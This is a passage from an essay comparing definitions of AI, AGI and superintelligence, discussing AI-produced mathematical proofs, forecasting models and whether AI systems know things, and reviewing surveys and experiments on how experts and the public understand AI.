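Choosing which people to compare a machine with is difficult. Emmert-Streib and colleagues point out that the best person at one task is rarely the best at another. If a machine has to equal the best human performer at every task, it is being compared with an imaginary person who has everyone's talents combined. No actual person would qualify as generally intelligent under that standard.

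*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on which mental abilities tend to go together in people. Ten broad abilities count for 10 per cent each, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

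On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, in 2025, scored 57. The second total hides big differences between the abilities:

| Ability | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 |

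The zero is for storing new information from experience, which is hard for a model whose parameters stay fixed after training. The high score for general knowledge is for answering questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. That score doesn't show whether GPT-5 knows the answers in the philosophers' stronger sense. Hendrycks and colleagues count avoiding hallucinations as part of a different ability, retrieval from long-term memory, so a model could score well for knowledge and badly for avoiding hallucinations.

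Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. The objection doesn't affect the definition of AGI, since a system with no memory storage can't score more than 90. But lower scores are harder to interpret, because a system at 90 per cent might lack one crucial ability or be slightly weak in all ten.

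The intuition about memory isn't decisive either. Some people with severe amnesia can hardly form new memories, and we would still call them intelligent, though they would struggle in most jobs. Perhaps Reynolds's example shows that usefulness and intelligence don't always go together. Hendrycks and colleagues accept something like this, because they say their score measures human-level ability and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

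Borrowing tests from psychology creates a further problem. The theory groups abilities by how they vary among people, and a person who is excellent at calculus can nearly always remember last week. Machines don't have to follow that pattern, so a test that works as a sample of a person's wider abilities may reveal little about what else a machine can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the precision of the comparison with an educated adult, but notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether a system qualifies if it can do the tasks only when someone prompts it.

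Definitions of superintelligence vary as well. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing it until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it, described systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators had introduced the month before, requires less ability. An artificial superintelligence under the bill need only match or exceed people in most domains, though it must also be able to work autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to modify itself to escape human control. A system that only matched people but met the other conditions would be superintelligent under the bill and not under the statement. Many writers would call it an AGI.

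### Three programs compared

The table applies nine of these definitions to a spam filter trained on labelled emails, Deep Blue, and a current chatbot.

| Definition | Spam filter | Deep Blue | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky: does what would take intelligence in a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, with the guidelines | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| OECD definition | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
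| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Searle's strong AI | No, in his view | No, in his view | No, in his view |
| Universal intelligence | Very low | Very low | Higher, but incomputable |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Narrow | Narrow, 99th percentile | General, level disputed |
| AGI score out of 100 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 57 (GPT-5, 2025) |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | Only at chess | Not in virtually all domains |

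The score for GPT-5 and the level for Deep Blue are published ratings. Most of the other entries are inferences from the wording, and some are open to argument. For example, it is unclear whether Deep Blue qualifies under the American statute. It chose moves for an objective that people had defined, but its programmers supplied much of its model of chess, whereas the statute describes systems that form their models by automated analysis. The OECD's page lists knowledge-based methods among the techniques that "AI" usually covers, which favours including Deep Blue, but the definition requires the system to infer how to produce its outputs.

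The spam filter is the clearest case of a program that counts as AI in law but has almost none of the abilities that writers on superintelligence discuss. A company that uses one can truthfully report that it uses AI, so a survey that counts it as an AI adopter is not evidence that businesses are using anything close to AGI.

Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaZero would meet the EU's definition of AI, because it learned by playing against itself. Its AGI score would still be near zero, since skill at chess, Go and shogi would barely help it on tests of reading, memory or general knowledge.

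## What systems in use show about knowledge and generality

Narrow AI systems are still common in 2026, and some are better than any person at their task. Deep Blue could play chess and AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins, but neither can write a letter. General-purpose models are now in use too, though for decades people could say that such systems existed only in theory. They write letters and software, answer questions on most subjects, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People still disagree about whether these models are good enough at enough things to count as AGI, and about whether they know anything.

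### A hurricane forecaster

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext model predicts the track, strength and wind structure of tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The company equates this gain with about a decade of progress in meteorology. TechSpot reported early figures for the 2025 Atlantic season in which DeepMind's model beat both the official forecasts, which people issue, and "consensus" forecasts that blend several models. (The figures left out the main European model, long the benchmark, though it probably did no better.)

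A reliabilist could argue that WeatherNext knows roughly where a storm is heading. Its forecasts are usually close, and they are sensitive, since a different atmosphere would have led to a different forecast. But hardly anyone would say that WeatherNext believes the storm will hit Florida. It can't tell anyone to leave, say which hospitals to evacuate first, or do anything else that depends on where the storm will go, so it has very few of the dispositions that a dispositional theory would count as belief.

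So a system's narrowness can affect whether it knows things, at least indirectly. A small child who knows there is milk in the fridge can use that fact to get a drink or to answer her brother. A system with one kind of output can use its information in only one way, which makes it harder to call that information a belief rather than a step in a calculation. A chatbot can use its information in more ways, so it is easier to call that information a belief, even on subjects where the chatbot is much less accurate than WeatherNext is about storms.

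### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, for example to draw graphics or run language models. The textbook method for two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 it was down to about 2.37, as *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) recounts. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected that better methods would eventually bring it arbitrarily close to 2.

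The limit is 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI published methods in October 2026 that get arbitrarily close to 9/4, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can do better. The textbook method takes a billion multiplications to multiply two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns. The November theorem implies that any exact arithmetic method needs at least about 2.8 million multiplications and divisions for the same task, however many additions it uses.

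The proof starts from checking lists for repeated items, a task that seems unrelated to matrices. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that a network can do this by sorting a list and comparing neighbouring items. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into a single network smaller than the proven minimum for the task. The exponent therefore can't be below 9/4.

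OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model with producing the papers. The company's staff set the problem and published the result, warning that such manuscripts are research material and still need checking. They also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean version covers only methods that don't use division, while the theorem in the paper also allows division.

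The paper also contained a result that OpenAI did not announce. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), two outsiders, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that the paper set a new minimum on the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for repeats. The number of gates must grow faster than the list. Nobody had proved anything like this for general circuits, and Williams said researchers had considered such problems essentially a black hole since the early 1970s. Zamir thinks this result may matter more than the exponent. It takes little mathematics beyond what Lean checked, and he is sure it is correct, but he doesn't know whether anyone at OpenAI reviewed the paper before releasing it.

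So for several days, everyone may have had access to a major theorem that no person knew. This is a problem for the view that a language model is like a map, and that any knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. Someone who holds this view can reply that nobody knew the theorem yet, just as a printed table of logarithms may contain numbers that nobody has read. But a table doesn't do anything with its numbers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes the bound on circuits as an intermediate step, so the model relied on it to reach its conclusion about matrices. Relying on a claim in further reasoning is a large part of what we normally mean by believing it.

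On the other hand, a mathematician who had proved this bound would have put it in the title. Zamir complains that an AI can complete its assigned task without mentioning that it has found something more important. The model may have known that the bound held without knowing why it mattered, or it may have just followed its instructions. Asking it which of its intermediate results was the most significant would have been an easy way to find out.

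The proof does count against one sceptical view, that models produce whatever a well-informed text would contain. Before October, a well-informed text about the exponent would probably have given 2 as the best guess. Earlier, in May 2026, an OpenAI model also went against expert opinion by disproving Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who thinks a person would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, and know a specialised branch of number theory that few people would have thought relevant. He credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. The model learned those techniques from its training text and used them to reach a conclusion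 that the text did not contain.

### Who a computer check justifies

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

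Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Then Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it suggested how long a certain chain of transformations should be, a suggestion Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

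Instead of an ordinary paper, he released about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic and from earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is rigid and literal, unlike Claude, which is a statistical language model. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. By the next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community had confirmed that the proof passed, that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and that it used no extra assumptions.

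People who read that announcement know that the hypothesis is true much as someone knows the temperature from a good thermometer. Their evidence is a reliable instrument and the word of the people who used it. Sometimes the evidence is weaker. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen had not yet digested the argument of another AI proof, which built on his own work, but he presumed it was correct because there was "supposedly" a Lean version.

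None of this gives anyone much understanding. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer this at all. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of it. People may come to understand it fairly soon, though. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof has already been cut to 300,000 lines and that some leading mathematicians are starting to follow it.

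It is less clear whether the check also justifies Claude's belief. A mathematician's proof justifies her belief in a theorem before any referee reads it, and the referee's approval gives other people a reason to believe her. By the same reasoning, if Claude believed the hypothesis because of the argument it had written, it was justified before the Lean community ran anything. It would also have had a reason that it could state and others could inspect, which BonJour's clairvoyant lacked.

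But a proof justifies someone's belief only if they can tell good proofs from bad ones, and language models sometimes confidently present bad proofs as correct. A reliabilist has to decide whether to measure Claude alone or Claude together with Lean. Nobody has published how often Claude's unchecked proofs of hard theorems are right. Claude and Lean together are extremely reliable, because a proof that passes Lean's check is almost certainly correct. Claude presumably had access to Lean's results as it worked, since it would be very hard to write 17 million lines of Lean without running the checker. If so, the best candidate for a justified believer is the agent, meaning the model together with its tools. If only people had seen the results, the check would have justified only their belief.

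It is also hard to say how long Claude knew the result, if it ever did. Its parameters did not change during the work, so a new session of the same model, with no web access or notes, would presumably answer that the Riemann hypothesis is unproved. In other cases it is unclear which agent would know the result. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents in September to settle a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Perhaps no single agent ever had the whole argument, though the same can be true of people in a large scientific collaboration.

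Much AI-assisted mathematics avoids these puzzles because people still check the proofs. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), for instance, is about fast ways to connect every point in a network using links with nearly the shortest total length. The paper acknowledges that the ideas behind two of its theorems came out of discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, and that its authors verified everything themselves. They know the theorems because they followed the proofs, whether or not Astra knows them.

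### Uneven ability

Models from the same families still get many facts wrong. In October, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about a fifth of the questions in Artificial Analysis's factual test. If a chatbot tells a voter the right registration deadline but often gets such dates wrong, its answer could easily have been false, which is a reason to deny that it knew. Unlike theorems, deadlines can also go out of date after a model's training ends. So the same system may, like a human mathematician, know a good deal of number theory and not know when people in Ohio have to register.

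One explanation for the pattern is that models do best where a computer can check their work. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But models can fail even at code, which is fairly easy to test. The programmer Armin Ronacher asked a team of agents running on Astra to build a version of the Python language with some new features, and let the model decide how to organise the work. Ronacher writes that the team had delivered nothing of value after 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens. He has since had similar trouble with Astra in ordinary programming.

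A chatbot that proved theorems brilliantly and explained voting rules badly would be uneven but not narrow, because it could do both. Whether it is AGI depends partly on how a definition combines strengths and weaknesses. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' score, the Riemann proof adds nothing, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. Further proofs would add nothing either, while a modest improvement in storing new memories would raise the total.

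### Successes without controls

The proofs are correct, but they include only the successful attempts. When OpenAI released solutions to ten major problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Without a list of the failures, nobody outside the company can work out a success rate.

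It is also hard to tell what a success shows about a particular model. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that OpenAI's result on Erdős's conjecture had no controls. The problem might have been unusually easy for AI, or an older model might have solved it if asked. A mathematician soon confirmed the second possibility by getting ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. In November a study in the journal *PNAS* reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had reproduced it autonomously in eight attempts, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. The original announcement was therefore weaker evidence of a leap by the new model than it had seemed, and it was better evidence of what models already in use could do.

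Yudkowsky argues that this sort of doubt doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. That is a good answer to the charge that companies pick easy problems, but it doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's and how much was Alpöge's. Nobody gave Claude the problem without Alpöge, or gave Alpöge a weaker model and the same six weeks. Alpöge's account is candid and detailed, but people can't always tell which of their hints mattered.

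The evidence about hurricanes is much better in this respect. Forecasters issue predictions before anyone knows the outcome, and the US National Hurricane Center later compares them with what each storm did, as The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* describes. Bad forecasts stay in the record along with good ones. Mathematicians could do something similar by fixing a list of open problems and a computing budget in advance and publishing every attempt. They would learn how capable the models were, but this wouldn't settle whether the models believed their own theorems, because people disagree about what belief is.

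### Tools, general systems or AGI

People can regard current systems as familiar kinds of tools and still accept that they are powerful. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", which leaves the person in charge. OpenAI's policy on credit also fits this view. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company will seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that the experts who explain the results will get credit for their write-ups. But this policy is weak evidence about what the models are, and the hidden theorem fits the jockey comparison poorly, since nobody was directing the work towards it.

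Yann LeCun's objection is about ability. After Elon Musk said that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, and no robots that came close to an 8-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also records replies that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. LeCun's examples are good evidence against superintelligence in Bostrom's broad sense, but weaker evidence against AGI, because most definitions of AGI concern mental tasks and don't require a body.

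The best-known case that AGI is already here came out in February 2026, months before any of these proofs. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their evidence was mainly that the best systems can do many of the clever things people do, across different kinds of problem. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The slip matters because "general intelligence" may require only a wide range of abilities at a decent level, whereas many definitions of AGI require matching people at most mental tasks. The autumn's proofs strengthen the case that models can match people at the hardest parts of mathematics, but they provide little evidence about most other tasks.

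Others think the systems are general but too uneven to count as AGI, or at least that AGI is still to come. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who helped popularise the term, recently raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to Inc. Russia, so he evidently doesn't think it has arrived. Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, said in October that some models were already superhuman in specific fields but still struggled with tasks that people find easy. He thought superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away.

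Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, agrees with Musk that the Riemann proof marks the arrival of superintelligence, and he has given the fullest argument for it. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that proving the hypothesis was harder than the main intellectual work of nearly every other field. He says that where models still fall short, they lack context, know-how and knowledge of the field rather than "raw intelligence".

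Wang may be right about that, but a voter who needs to know a deadline wants the kind of knowledge he sets aside. He also assumes that a mind capable of the hardest task can manage the easier ones, which is a fair guess about people but not necessarily about machines. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding would be a reasonable test of Wang's claim if the model had to deal with the caterer, the budget and both families, and if someone other than the company judged the result.

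## What experts and the public mean by the words

Fierro and colleagues, who tested Llama on platypuses, also asked philosophers and computer scientists what they thought knowledge was and whether language models had any. Of the 105 people who replied, 53 considered themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The rest were both or neither, including mathematicians and cognitive scientists.

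Respondents rated an informal statement of each of the five definitions on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreement and ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
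| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Some of these results may be due to the questionnaire's wording. It didn't mention that Sartwell's version of true belief requires a person to believe everything that follows from what they know, a requirement that might have put off some of the computer scientists who agreed with it. The predictive definition included the word "useful", and Fierro and colleagues suspect that some respondents took it to mean that all knowledge must serve somebody's goals. Their paper also describes Williamson's view as making truth relative to the knower. If the questionnaire did the same, many philosophers may have been rejecting relativism rather than the idea that knowledge is basic.

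When asked whether language models know things now, 11 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 54 per cent said no. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no. More people in both groups thought models could know things in theory. Among the philosophers, 24 per cent said yes and 33 per cent no, and among the computer scientists, 55 per cent said yes and 21 per cent no. The others were undecided or found the question unclear.

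Fierro and colleagues think philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether models know things because they prefer slightly different definitions of knowledge. That may be part of the reason, but justification and virtue were the most popular definitions in both groups, and computer scientists were still three times as likely to say that models do. Perhaps the computer scientists were more willing to accept that a model has beliefs. They also rated their understanding of language models higher than the philosophers did, and their understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, lower.

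Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can have knowledge. So among those who said that models could never know anything, at least a third of the philosophers and two thirds of the computer scientists did not rule out all non-human knowledge. They may have been thinking of animals, since Fierro and colleagues deliberately left "non-human" vague. Someone might think, for example, that a sniffer dog knows which suitcase smells of drugs but that a language model is only a tool.

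Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and their own contacts. The 11 per cent of philosophers who said yes were about six people, and the 34 per cent of computer scientists were about 13. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between two random samples of this size, but these samples weren't random. The survey is reasonable evidence that the two professions tend to disagree, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of what proportion of each would say yes.

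Fierro and colleagues published the survey in November 2024, so its respondents hadn't seen the coding agents or the mathematical proofs of 2026. Those who said that models could know things in theory, but didn't yet, may have changed their minds since. Respondents who agree with Searle that running a program can never produce understanding have had less reason to.

A survey of this kind cannot establish whether a model knows that Paris is the capital of France. If most people called whales fish, a survey would show how they use the word "fish", but somebody would still have to examine a whale to find out whether it had lungs. How people use "know" is relevant to what the word means, and philosophers rely on such usage when they ask whether John knows there is a sheep in the field. But the answer for language models also depends on what happens inside them, and a respondent's opinion about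 that is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

### Researchers' definitions and official ones

The best-known comparison of how researchers and officials define AI predates ChatGPT. In two surveys in 2019, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, questioned 98 and then 86 AI researchers. In the first survey they named six technologies and asked whether each was based on AI, without saying what AI was. These are the shares who agreed:

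| Technology | Agreed that it is based on AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Cameras that read number plates | 80% |
| Software that compares police photographs | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared cameras | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Most of these researchers used "AI" for quite narrow systems, but officials may use it more strictly. Krafft and colleagues cite earlier research in which city employees did not classify the number-plate readers or the photograph software as AI. If a law on "AI" did not define the term, officials like these might not apply the law to the police software that researchers would expect it to cover.

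Krafft and colleagues sorted definitions of AI by whether they compare machines with people or with an ideal standard, such as achieving a given goal as well as possible. In the second survey, 66 per cent of the researchers thought an ideal standard mattered most. Krafft and colleagues also examined 40 policy documents that governments, companies and other organisations published between 2017 and 2019. By contrast, 57 per cent of the definitions in these documents compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

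They concluded that officials who define AI by comparison with people may worry too much about future machines and neglect the systems already in use. This doesn't follow, because a comparison with people can include existing software. One of their own examples, from a British House of Commons committee, defines AI as statistical tools and algorithms that simulate elements of human behaviour "such as learning, reasoning and classification". A spam filter classifies emails, so this definition covers it, as Minsky's does.

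As a check, Krafft and colleagues looked for the word "human" and found it in 28 per cent of the researchers' definitions and 62 per cent of the official ones. This test is crude. They recommended the OECD's 2019 definition because it covers current technology, but their test would have grouped it with definitions that compare machines with people, because it mentions "human-defined objectives". The current OECD and EU definitions don't compare machines with people, so the difference Krafft and colleagues found no longer holds for two of the most influential official texts.

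The same researchers disagreed more about future AI than about present AI. Over 80 per cent considered economic inequality and discrimination relevant issues for AI research, while 42 per cent considered threats to humanity's existence relevant.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes another survey, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. This much-cited figure is hard to interpret without knowing what each researcher took "human-level" to mean. One might have imagined a program that could do most office work, and another a machine that could out-plan any government. They might give very different probabilities and still agree about how dangerous each machine would be.

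### What the public counts as AI

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29 per cent mentioned chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*; 7 per cent mentioned images and videos; and 6 per cent mentioned generative AI or language models. The other half gave a less common answer or none.

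Americans' most common first thought about AI is a product that many of them use, and far fewer think first of a superhuman machine. Robots seem to have been more prominent before ChatGPT. Krafft and colleagues cite a British survey in which a quarter of the people who described AI (155 of 622) equated it with robots. The countries and questions differed, so this is only weak evidence of a change. A first thought also isn't a definition, since someone who thinks of ChatGPT when a pollster calls may still have *The Terminator* in mind when she says that AI frightens her.

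Answers to Pew's question about how often people interact with AI show that the public uses the word more narrowly than the law does. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly four in ten said they did so at least several times a day, but about a third said less often than several times a week. Under the EU's definition, a spam filter trained on labelled emails is AI, so most people with an email account benefit from AI every day. That third either don't count such software as AI or don't think of it as something they interact with.

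Many people also can't tell when they are using AI. In the same survey, 60 per cent said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 per cent weren't sure whether they did. A Cheddar report on a 2025 poll noted that searching for information was the most common use of AI, and that the poll might still have undercounted it because people don't always realise they are using AI.

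These polls reveal less about whether people think chatbots know things. About four in ten American adults use chatbots to look for information. Three in ten say chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5 per cent say chatbots make them less informed. Most people who don't use chatbots cite possible inaccuracies as one reason. But people can say a newspaper keeps them informed without thinking the newspaper knows anything. So the figures neither support nor undermine Cappelen and Dever's claim that hundreds of millions of people think ChatGPT understands their questions.

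To test that claim, a pollster would have to ask directly and separately about knowing, understanding and feeling, because someone might think that a chatbot knows the capital of France but feels nothing. The wording would also matter. More people would probably say yes to "Does ChatGPT know the capital of France?" than to "Does ChatGPT know anything?", because many would take the first question to be only about whether it gives the right answer.

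### One system under several names

People can call the same system "AI", "an algorithm" or "a computer program", and their choice sometimes affects what others think of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in two experiments (*Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, 2022). In the first, 397 people, most of them British, each rated one of ten terms without a description of a particular system. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "computer" or "automated system", and as more human-like than most of the other terms. The choice of term explained 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18 per cent in how capable it seemed and 14 per cent in how human-like it seemed.

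These effects are large, but they mostly reflect what the words bring to mind. Most people are more familiar with computers than with "sophisticated statistical models", another of the ten terms, so someone who rates the two differently is not being misled by a label.

The same people also judged whether the system would be better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness, and the term made no significant difference. On a five-point scale, the estimate for each of the other terms was within 0.14 points of the one for "artificial intelligence", while the estimates for predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness were more than 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a person may have hidden some of the term's effect, because participants might have thought of every system as "not a human".

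The second experiment was a better test of renaming. Langer and colleagues gave 622 people a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system told him which machine part to check. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Within each version, the researchers changed only the name of the decision-maker, using six terms for the system and "a manager" for comparison.

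People thought a decision about Chris's performance was fairer if it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than if it came from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". But the "sophisticated statistical model" got the lowest ratings for telling Chris which part to check. So calling something AI doesn't always make people trust it less.

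Langer and colleagues add that the choice of term can change a study's conclusions. An earlier study by Min Kyung Lee found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four terms, people trusted it significantly less than the manager. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so wording alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

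### Human-like descriptions

Critics of AI journalism often object to verbs such as "think" and "decide", which may mislead readers more than the name "AI" does. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such language between January and May 2026. Their final sample was 815 people living in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of these readers got a version with human-like language, such as a statement that nobody fully understands how the models think and make their decisions. The other half read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models.

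Before and after reading, the participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will match or replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared how much the answers changed in each group. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no difference.

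With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two kinds of language on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no difference on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured a difference on one, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

This is fairly good evidence that human-like wording doesn't quickly change people's opinions on such questions, though Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure might. The experiment didn't test McDermott's warning about wishful names, because none of its 13 measures was about whether AI understands anything. Langer and colleagues may have found larger effects because their participants were given only a few sentences about the system, so its name was a large part of what they knew about it.

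The claims a text makes about AI seem to matter more. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and the readers became more negative about its effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but they answered different questions about it before and after reading, which may explain some of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI.

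### Catastrophe warnings and present harms

Some critics think that warnings about catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, increases hype and investment. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the warnings. Even if the warnings did attract money, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

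Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract ordinary people. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All the participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter if they happened. The June experiment used all three ratings.

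The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the warnings also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the difference in those ratings between people who read the warnings and people who read nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance alone, corrected for the number of comparisons.

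| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

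The only difference that clearly passes the usual 0.05 threshold is an increase. The drop in May comes very close, and it is the only result that fits the idea of distraction. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger, so it was probably a fluke, though the June result doesn't rule out a small effect.

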